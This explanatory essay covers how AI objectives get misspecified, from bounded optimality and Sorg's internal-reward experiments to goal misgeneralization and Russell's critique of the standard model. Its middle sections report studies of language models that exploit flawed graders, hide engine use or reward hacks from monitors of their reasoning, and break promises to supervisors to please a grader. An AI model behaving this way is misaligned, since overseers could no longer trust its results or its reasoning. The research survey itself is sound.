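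They prove that if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people, then some objective that rises with every attribute makes the optimizer choose a state that bad. The frontier is the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. In the ten-unit example, every division of the resource lies on the frontier. An objective that values each unit of the second good at 99% of a unit of the first, but ignores diminishing returns, is highest at x = 10. A strong optimizer therefore gives the second good nothing, even though the designer included both goods and weighted them almost equally.

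An objective that is accurate in most situations can still give the worst one the highest score. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An objective can agree exactly with people's values on the other three settings and still score the crash highest. They also prove that, in a world that varies continuously, an objective can pass any test that allows even a small rate of disagreement and still be highest at the worst possible state. The proof adds a narrow spike to the true objective at that state. They admit that such a spike is not very natural, and their theorems show that these objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

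### Why a weaker machine can be safer

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers objectives that score only outcomes. U is one of these, because an outcome can be a whole history. The paper compares two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective could rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The paper calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

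They conclude that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of almost any fixed objective of this kind ends in catastrophe, and that avoiding this would take a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, as in the second row of the ten-unit table. The conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the designer fixes the objective without access to what the agent learns about its environment. The second is that, in the settings they have in mind, the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing. Someone who thinks a reasonable objective will steer even a very capable machine towards fairly ordinary outcomes can reject the second assumption, and with it much of the conclusion.

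Some errors, such as doubling every score, leave the ranking of the options unchanged and are harmless however powerful the optimizer is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that as optimization increases, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

Whether searching harder helps depends partly on how errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers choosing the option with the highest stated score from a large set, where the stated score is an imperfect guide to the true goal. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the top options score highly mostly because of their errors, and searching harder becomes useless or, in the worst case, harmful.

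A small, badly placed error in the stated objective can also make a better optimizer do worse by the intended one. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal, and after reaching the goal it must go through a long period without reward. If the stated objective gives the intermediate state just a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent earns the highest average score by staying in the intermediate state forever.

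### Measurements on trained models

Reward hacking is researchers' term for a system raising its score by exploiting a flaw in the stated objective. In the classic 2023 experiment, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, Gao and colleagues used a fixed scoring model to stand in for human judges and optimized language models against an imperfect copy of it. As optimization moved a model further from its starting point, its score from the original scoring model rose and then fell, as in the ten-unit table.

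More recently, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a language model against a scoring model that imitated an expert one, and repeatedly updated this objective during training. When the scoring model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the language model over-optimized against it again within 200 training steps. A scoring model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more resistant to over-optimization. Updating the objective can therefore work for a while, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof suggests, but the updates may have to be very frequent.

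More training on a score can also make exploitation more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks that require software tools and recorded how often they exploited flaws in the tasks or the scoring. The rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate and sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, which had a rate of 0.6%. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one model family on one benchmark, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

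The benchmark's other results support that warning. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2%, and neither exploited a flaw. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited flaws at a rate of 0.9%. A model can therefore be better at a task without exploiting flaws more often. The results don't show that ability reduces exploitation, because the models also differ in their training.

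A model may still need some minimum ability to exploit a flawed objective. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models of different sizes in an environment with a flawed grader. Visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable ability to reason about what the grader would accept, and both appeared only above a certain size. Three families of models with seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, ended training with hack rates between 45% and 50%. Models below the threshold were safer in this environment because they could not find the flaw.

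Rates are much higher when researchers plant an easy shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine learning tasks, each with an optional way to inflate the score, and classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed the validity of the result lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognized as invalid. The tasks were synthetic and used three kinds of shortcut, so the figure measures what agents do when they have an opportunity to cheat, not how often ordinary work provides one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

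Some apparent hacks come from an unclear instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play against a strong chess program as a test of its "ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own reasoning. It played five more games without the engine and lost. Five games is a small sample, but the change from 20 out of 20 to none is large. Clarifying the objective was enough to stop the engine use here because the designer knew what the instruction was missing.

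Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the scoring also put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The pressure applied to what the model wrote about its hacks, so it did not affect hacks that the model left unmentioned.

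Features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common during the same run. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of hacking while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The first run was not part of any production model, so its figures are better evidence of the mechanism than of the usual size of its effect.

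### Recommender systems and their users

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that ranking by engagement contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell makes the stronger claim that a system trained to maximize clicks can do so by changing its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Users' preferences would then be among the variables that the objective does not protect. A system has this incentive only if later clicks count toward its score, though a system scored only on the next click may still change its users.

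Good evidence supports the weaker claim that clicks are a poor measure of what users want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, and said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. These findings show a gap between the stated and intended objectives, but they do not establish a lasting change in users.

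Testing whether ranking changes people requires assigning it at random and measuring their attitudes afterwards. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US election, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly. This is evidence against a large effect within months. The experiment provides little evidence about effects that build up over years, or about effects that reach all users because publishers change what they write.

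Ranking can shift attitudes under other conditions. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days. Users' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more. The researchers chose these rankings for their expected effect on attitudes, so the experiment shows that a feed can change its users slightly. It doesn't show that a system trained on clicks learns to do so, and there is still little evidence for Russell's stronger claim.

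## Why the goal built into an agent can differ from the designer's objective

A chess program that looks a few moves ahead needs a way to compare the positions it reaches. Its designer may give it points for capturing the opposing queen, although the designer only wants it to win. "Objective" could refer to either winning or the points. Winning is the performance measure, the external standard for judging the program, while the points are its internal reward, which it computes and chooses moves to increase.

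In reinforcement learning, one reward function usually serves as both the designer's objective and the agent's goal. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that designers can do better by separating the two. A robot rarely receives rewards from an external critic, so the designer has to build the component that computes them. That component can compute something other than the designer's objective.

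### Searching for the best internal reward

Satinder Singh and colleagues posed this problem in 2009 for animals, whose drives evolution selects. Sorg, a doctoral student of Singh and Richard Lewis, applied it to machines. The designer starts with a measure U and a set **R** of candidate internal rewards. For each candidate R, the designer builds an agent that pursues R, lets it act, and uses U to score the resulting history h. The optimal internal reward is the candidate whose agent has the highest expected score:

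R* = arg max<sub>R ∈ **R**</sub> E[U(h) | the agent pursues R]

The agent chooses its actions by its internal reward R, while the designer judges the outcome by U. In bounded optimality terms, the designer looks for the program with the highest V among programs that share a design and differ only in their internal reward. If one of these programs uses the designer's own reward, the best program does at least as well as that one.

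An agent without limits can always work out the best way to pursue the designer's reward. Doing so already gives it the highest expected score any agent could have, so a different internal reward cannot raise its score. A limited agent that pursues the designer's reward may score well below that, and a different internal reward can recover some of the difference.

Sorg tested this with a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid, where walls form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. U is the number of worms eaten. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some squares it must plan eight steps ahead to reach the worm. If it plans only three steps ahead and the worm is further away, none of the plans it considers reaches the worm, so it moves at random.

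Sorg added a bonus of 1 − 1/c to the internal reward, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for repeating an action after one step and 0.9 after ten. It makes the bird explore systematically until the worm comes within range. The bonus made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, and a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead already did as well as possible with the designer's reward. It helped birds between those extremes a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as one that planned two steps further without it.

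A bad model of the world can harm performance more than short planning. In the next experiment, the bird could plan without limit, but it saw the worm only when standing on it. Its model also left out which corridors the bird had already checked. Sorg ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
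| Pursues the designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Pursues worms plus the exploration bonus | 74.5 |
| Pursues the designer's reward and tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The bird whose goal was exactly the designer's objective did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random, because it kept returning to the same empty spot. The best internal reward that Sorg found weighted the exploration bonus nearly seven times as heavily as a worm. Improved tracking worked even better, but it requires more computation.

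In a third experiment, the bird's sensors could not distinguish two squares inside a dark room. With the designer's reward, the bird repeatedly entered the room and came out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. An internal reward that penalized visits to places where the model's predictions were poor raised the bird's catch from 13.8 to 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps.

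### When the best internal reward reverses the designer's preferences

The best internal reward can also rank outcomes in the opposite order from the designer. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent learns by trial and error in a six-by-six grid. It can eat worms in one corner, or carry a worm around barriers to another corner and eat a fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best internal reward at each length.

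The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn but would not have time to benefit. In that range, the best internal reward was strongly positive for eating worms and strongly negative for eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, it was positive for fish and negative for worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait on the way to the fish. An agent with the designer's preferences did not do well from fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps. Even with longer lifetimes, it scored about 450 points less than the agent with the best internal reward.

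Sorg compares such rewards to the fear of snakes, following an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. People often stay afraid of a snake even after learning that it is harmless. They are poor at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can kill them, so a general fear may help them survive better than judging each snake separately.

Sorg's worlds are small, and he found the rewards for these experiments by simulating many candidates. But the results still show that giving a limited agent the designer's objective is not always the best way to serve that objective. Sorg assumes that the designer's measure is correct. If it is wrong, the same search finds the internal reward that makes the agent score best on the wrong measure.

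### Equal scores, different goals

An internal reward that suits one setting may not suit another. Sorg compared two agents, one with the best internal reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and the other with the best for 26,000. The first agent settled on eating worms, while the second learned to fish and had overtaken it by step 26,000. Even with more time, the first agent would still avoid fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm.

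Bounded optimality cannot rule out such a goal, because it compares programs only by their average score over the environment class. Situations outside the class have probability zero, so they don't affect the average. Two programs that do equally well inside the class are therefore equally optimal, even if they behave differently outside it. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that several chess programs may tie for the best expected performance, and they call each "a suitable candidate".

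*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, a program that goes to the cheese and a program that goes to the corner score the same in every maze. If someone moves the cheese, the second program takes the mouse to an empty corner.

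Adding a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere breaks the tie, but that helps only if the designer finds the exact optimum. Training usually stops at a program that scores within a small amount ε of the best. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the mazes in which the two goals conflict have a total probability of at most ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some program within ε of the best then pursues the wrong goal perfectly. For example, failing completely in 1% of mazes lowers the average score by at most 0.01. If the mix of mazes later changes so that the goals conflict in a share β of them, and pursuing the wrong goal can lower the score by more than C in each of those, such a program can score more than βC below the best.

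An agent on limited hardware can do better by the designer's measure if it is built with the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and a slow machine that searches for it runs out of time in 2% of all mazes. Going straight to the corner scores 0.99 and searching scores 0.98, so the program that ignores the cheese is better. On a faster machine that always finishes in time, searching scores 1 and becomes the better program. The designer's measure is correct on both machines, but the extra computing power makes finding the cheese the better goal to build in.

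A defender of bounded optimality could say that the designer should have included the right mazes with the right probabilities. That fairly explains the mistake when the mix of mazes changes, but not in the slow machine's case, where the probabilities were correct. Designers are also no better at foreseeing every situation than at writing every contingency into an objective.

### Goals that agents acquire in training

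Unlike in the examples so far, a learning algorithm can produce a program with a goal that nobody wrote into it. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered the case in which the learned program is an optimizer with its own objective. The algorithm selects programs by their training scores, so the program's objective only has to produce good scores in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes this case from that of an agent that learns a goal suited to its training but applies it wrongly elsewhere. It adds that a learned optimizer may conceal its objective.

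Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known example from a video game. The agent earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin, so the reward was specified correctly. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

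Correct labels have the same limitation as correct rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns from labels that are always right to judge whether code is correct. The system may learn to give the correct answer or the answer a human engineer would give. Either behavior does perfectly in training, but the two differ on code written to fool the engineer.

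Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often training must include cases that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. They varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was away from the corner, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the corner until the share reached about 10%. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the dish was the wrong goal, 1% was enough. A third game, in which the agent could learn to collect more keys than it needed to open chests, also required about 10%. The necessary share therefore depends on the task, and a designer may not know which wrong goals to look for.

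They also tested a training method that automatically searches for difficult cases. An adversary chooses the mazes with the greatest regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. The agent trains to keep that worst-case regret small. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the best by this standard also comes within ε of the best expected score on any mix of the available mazes.

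The adversarial methods taught the mouse to seek cheese even when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of mazes. The most advanced method worked at every nonzero share tested, in all three games, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score in each maze. When it had to estimate those scores in the game with keys, it did worse than ordinary training. These methods also need mazes that distinguish the goals and a reward that is correct in those mazes. They offer protection by replacing the average in bounded optimality's definition of success with a worst case.

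When several goals earn the same training score, other features of training can determine which one the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Some had one target, and others had two in succession. They then presented each agent with 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had not appeared in its training.

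The agents chose fairly consistently between such objects, even though training had never rewarded a choice between them. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

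A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A designer may therefore be able to forecast some of an agent's goals from its training history. The evidence comes from one type of network and one learning algorithm in simple mazes, so it does not show how well such forecasts would work for larger systems.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

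Sorg's bird pursues its internal reward because its program adds up the predicted rewards of each plan and picks the plan with the largest total. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents produced by common training methods usually do not work this way. The argument covers methods that adjust a network to make rewarded actions more likely, without building a model of the environment. Training uses reward to adjust the network, but the network doesn't need to represent reward or act to obtain it.

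Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as those that recognize rubbish and pick it up. If training has made the robot pursue clean floors, it has no reason to seize the button, even if it later learns what the button does. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it could change that goal.

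One objection is that training selects agents for earning high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. As in the maze example, goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their overriding aim.

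*Two notions of a goal* points out that after training ends, a deployed agent still chooses actions, but feedback no longer changes the motives behind them. If the agent keeps learning, feedback continues to change its motives while it acts.

Turner acknowledges in the essay that the claim has exceptions, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader reply from the writer Gwern, who argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Sorg's planning agents support Gwern's argument because they use reward in their calculations. The disagreement is therefore partly about which algorithms will matter most.

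Language models complicate the argument, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed them. A language model has usually read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already reason about them in ways that training can strengthen. Reward hacking alone does not show that training has strengthened this reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without ever reasoning about reward.

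The full paper on that work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a more direct test. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended objective. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

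For each version, they trained two copies on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then took a coding test that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of neutral coding habits, such as how to write a loop, the model also tended to become more sensitive to the grader during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its preferences between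 other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards, but they don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possible motives, such as wanting each individual action to be reinforced, or wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. Several of these motives could produce the same training score but different behaviour afterwards.

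An agent may, as Turner argues, acquire some goal that accompanied reward in training. If it instead seeks reward itself, it serves the designer only while it expects a grader to reward what the designer wants. Even with a perfect grader, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the agent could still behave badly where no grading takes place.

If the performance measure and the probabilities are correct, the bounded-optimal program is the best choice for its machine. But that program may pursue the designer's objective, a useful substitute for it, or the score itself, or it may have no internal goal, like the one-line vacuum program. To find out which, the designer has to test the agent in situations where these possibilities lead to different actions, or examine how the program chooses its actions.

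## Russell's critique of the standard model and his earlier programme

In the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and build a machine to optimize it. Russell named this approach in 2019 and called it a dead end. Bounded optimality, the definition of AI success that he and Subramanian proposed in 1995, also judges a machine by a fixed objective that people supply, so the criticism seems to apply to it too. But Russell (2022) restated the criticism in *If We Succeed* without mentioning bounded optimality, and he had promoted both bounded optimality and the criticism for several years.

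### From an open question to a public warning

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook appeared in 1995, the same year as the paper on bounded optimality. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that the textbook's last section, "What If We Do Succeed?", pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. In his 2017 interview, he recalled that the problem of control was already obvious in 1994, since one only had to imagine being a gorilla and ask whether one's ancestors should have produced humans. But he did not yet understand well why people would lose control of AI. The comparison with gorillas was inexact, because gorillas never designed humans, whereas people design their machines.

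The 1995 paper has the same gap. Russell and Subramanian listed many directions for further work, including learning agents, delayed rewards and parallel computers, but none concerned how a designer should choose U. They wrote that a proof of bounded optimality yields, by definition, "an agent whose actual behaviour is desirable". They allowed that the framework might prove inadequate, and hoped that someone would then refute it "in an interesting way" and build a better one.

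Others who took up the idea raised different concerns. Das, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design but leaves two critical questions open: how to choose the set of problems on which to judge an agent, and how to design an agent when finding the provably best one is intractable. Both questions arise even if everyone agrees on the performance measure.

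In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning about objectives, after seeing Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel himself. He advised that people who cannot effectively interfere with a machine had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Russell and Subramanian did not cite him. In 2019 Russell called Wiener's paper prescient but little known.

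In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it, so that nobody has to write the objective down. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about the value of coffee.

He adds that this alone does not solve the control problem. A robot that adopted the inferred reward would want coffee for itself. The owner might also teach the robot more by showing it where the spare coffee is than by making a cup as usual, but in standard inverse reinforcement learning the robot only observes passively. Correcting these two flaws leads to assistance games, in which a person and a machine act together and only the person knows the objective at the start.

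Russell dates his change of mind to 2013, when he became convinced that the risk from AI more capable than people was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he spoke to an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at an art museum in London. He told them that success in building such AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. In April 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek repeated the point in a review of the film *Transcendence*. He later wrote that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his field posed a potential risk to humanity.

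Later in 2014 Russell gave the technical reason, which is that an optimizer often sets the variables its objective omits to extreme values. People could lose control of a machine they had designed themselves, without any malice on its part, because they had given it the wrong objective. This seems to be the explanation he had lacked in 1994.

### Promoting both ideas

Russell evidently still thought bounded optimality worth promoting two years after his public warning. *Rationality and Intelligence: A Brief Update* (2016), his revision of a paper he published in 1997, still presents bounded optimality as closer than perfect rationality to what people informally mean by intelligence, and as a way to narrow the gap between theory and practice. The revision adds a citation to his 1998 work on learning agents but does not cite Wiener or the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence,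 although Russell relied on both in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The omission is weak evidence about his views, because an update usually keeps to the subject of the original.

The 2017 interview is better evidence because it covers both subjects. Russell names the two contributions from the late 1980s and early 1990s of which he is most proud: bounded optimality and a technique for choosing which computations are worth doing. He later says that the danger comes from extremely competent machines with objectives whose solutions people turn out to dislike, as in the story of King Midas. He also recounts an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to calculate as many digits of π as possible turns the whole planet into a computer.

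Russell presents these stories as warnings about AI in general, not as objections to his own definition, but the definition does not rule out Minsky's machine. If the performance measure counts digits of π, the bounded-optimal program is the one that produces the most digits, and on sufficiently powerful hardware that could be a program that takes over the planet.

By 2019 Russell was arguing that the trouble with the standard model was that researchers might succeed too well, rather than that they might fail, because "the very definition of success in AI is wrong". He called for replacing part of the field's foundations, including its basic definitions. He and Subramanian had also wanted to replace AI's foundations in 1995, but their reason then was that no machine can achieve perfect rationality.

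Russell and Norvig also revised their textbook for its fourth edition to reflect the views in *Human Compatible*, according to *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023). In the first chapter, the section on beneficial machines describes the standard model as a useful guide so far but probably the wrong one in the long run, because it assumes that people will supply a fully specified objective. The preceding section, on acting rationally, keeps the idea of limited rationality, which means acting appropriately when there is no time for all the computations one might like to do.

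The fourth edition also rearranges the end of the book. The last chapter of the third edition, from 2010, included sections called "Are We Going in the Right Direction?" and "What If AI Does Succeed?" The fourth edition adds safety to the chapter on philosophy and ethics and closes with a chapter on the future of AI, with sections on components and architectures. Pearson's page for *Artificial Intelligence* lists safe AI among the new topics.

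Russell continued to discuss bounded optimality after *Human Compatible* came out. In the podcast episode *Stuart Russell: The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the interviewer, Bashir, spent about 23 minutes on rationality, bounded optimality and the choice of computations, and less than eight on *Human Compatible*. Bashir's questions partly determined the split, so it doesn't measure Russell's priorities.

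### What exactly Russell rejects

Russell starts by defining people as intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. Because machines have no objectives of their own, people have to supply the objectives.

Russell argues that the mistake was to apply this definition to machines as well as humans. It suits people because they are entitled to pursue their own ends, but machines have no such entitlement, and people build them to serve human ends. In *Human Compatible* he therefore proposes a different standard: machines are beneficial to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives.

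Changing one word has a large effect because our objectives are in us and not in the machine, which has to pursue them without knowing exactly what they are. It can learn about them from human behaviour, which for Russell includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction.

Russell describes the change as a move from a "unary" notion of AI, which is a property of the machine alone, to a "binary" one, which is a relation between the machine and people. Under the standard model, one can judge a machine by looking only at the machine and the objective it was given, but the new definition also requires looking at the people it is supposed to benefit. Bounded optimality already relates a program to its hardware and task environment, but it doesn't require the performance measure to have any connection with what people want.

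Russell's criticism of the standard model is conditional. He writes that it is not rational for people to use a machine with a fixed objective if there is a real chance that they want something else. If people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action, the standard model still applies, as an extreme special case of the new one. The danger of an objective depends on that scope. Computing digits of π is a safe objective for a pocket calculator, which can affect nothing beyond its display, but a dangerous one for Minsky's machine, which can affect the whole planet.

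The assumption of a known objective is also common outside AI. Control theorists minimize a cost, statisticians minimize an expected loss and economists maximize utility or welfare. Russell finds it surprising that AI researchers kept assuming a machine knows its objective perfectly after they accepted, in the 1980s, that it is inevitably uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions. The assumption may suit puzzles and games, but a system that recommends medical treatments does not initially know the preferences of the patient, family, doctors, insurers, hospital and taxpayers in each case.

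### Is bounded optimality part of the standard model?

In the 1995 definition of bounded optimality, the designer supplies a fixed function U, and the best program is the one that maximizes the expected value of U. Russell describes the standard model in almost the same terms, as machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by humans. In 2017 he presented bounded optimality as a way to define intelligence, which he understood as the ability to choose actions likely to achieve one's objectives. In 2019 he rejected that understanding for machines. The limits on speed and memory do not affect this argument, because they do not change how programs are scored.

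Bounded optimality can't be defended on the ground that U stays outside the machine while the standard model puts an objective into it. Russell counts reinforcement learning as part of the standard model, and a program trained that way need not contain its reward function either. The measure that the designer used to select the program is what matters to the people affected. The mail sorter with the wrong penalty misdirects letters even though no penalty appears in its program.

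A better defence is that the definition places very few constraints on U. The histories that U scores can include what people want, so a designer could define U to score each history by the preferences of the person the machine serves.

Suppose a company builds a robot that makes drinks. Of its customers, 60% want tea and 40% want coffee. The right drink scores 1, the wrong drink scores 0, and asking the owner subtracts 0.1 from the score because it is a small nuisance. A program that always makes tea has an expected score of 0.6, while one that asks first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the robot can ask and understand the answer in time, the program that asks is better by the 1995 definition, without amendment.

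The example also shows why Russell thinks uncertainty about objectives needs special treatment. If the robot could never learn more about its owner, the company could replace the uncertain objective with its average, 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, and lose nothing. Russell points out that this replacement is invalid when the robot could receive more evidence. A robot that optimized the average would still make tea after its owner had asked for coffee, because the request would not change the scores. He regards the flow of information about preferences while the machine runs as the primary difference between the standard model and the new one.

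Russell objects to an objective that people specify completely in advance, so that the machine has nothing left to learn about it. He does not object to all fixed objectives. In his own proposal, he writes, the robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human" and gets better at this as it learns the human's reward function. The 1995 definition permits a completely specified objective but does not require one.

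As a general definition, bounded optimality fits either the standard model or Russell's later alternative, depending on what the utility function U measures. As Russell and Subramanian used it, it belongs to the standard model. Russell does not draw this distinction himself, but the texts support it. In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example, the designer sets the value of a rejected letter, and nothing the machine observes can change it. Russell's later criticism of the standard model undermines their claim that a bounded-optimal system is desirable. Their case for comparing programs instead of single actions survives, because a machine that serves people's preferences still has limited time and memory.

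Even when U represents people's preferences, the designer still has to specify the problem correctly. The drinks company had to state what share of owners want coffee and how much of a nuisance asking would be. If it believed that fewer than 10% wanted coffee, asking would no longer seem worthwhile, and the bounded-optimal program would serve everyone tea without asking. The company would also have to define what counts as an owner's preference and, in a shared household, how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell lists that last question among the open problems of his own model.

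### Does anyone defend the standard model?

Some readers of *Human Compatible* object that nobody holds the view Russell attacks. In their view, researchers never decided that people should write down their goals with certainty. They adopted the standard model for convenience, because they needed some specification of the goal to do their work, and nearly all the algorithms they produced, from search to reinforcement learning, assume one. One exception is the study of human-robot interaction, where researchers have long struggled with goals that are hard to write down.

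This fairly describes how a lot of research is done, but Russell's argument is about what happens when people deploy the resulting systems, and it does not require anyone to believe in the standard model. An assumption that is harmless on a simulated Go board can do damage in a hospital. The objection also fits Russell's own earlier work poorly. He and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a description of what AI as a whole should study, and claimed that systems with the property are desirable. They were defending a definition of success, and Russell was still promoting it in 2016.

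The objection does suggest that the mistake is more an omission than a false belief. If so, researchers need methods that work without a complete objective more than they need persuading. Russell likewise wants researchers to remove the assumption of a known objective from search, game playing, planning, reinforcement learning and other areas, and to rebuild each area on a broader foundation.

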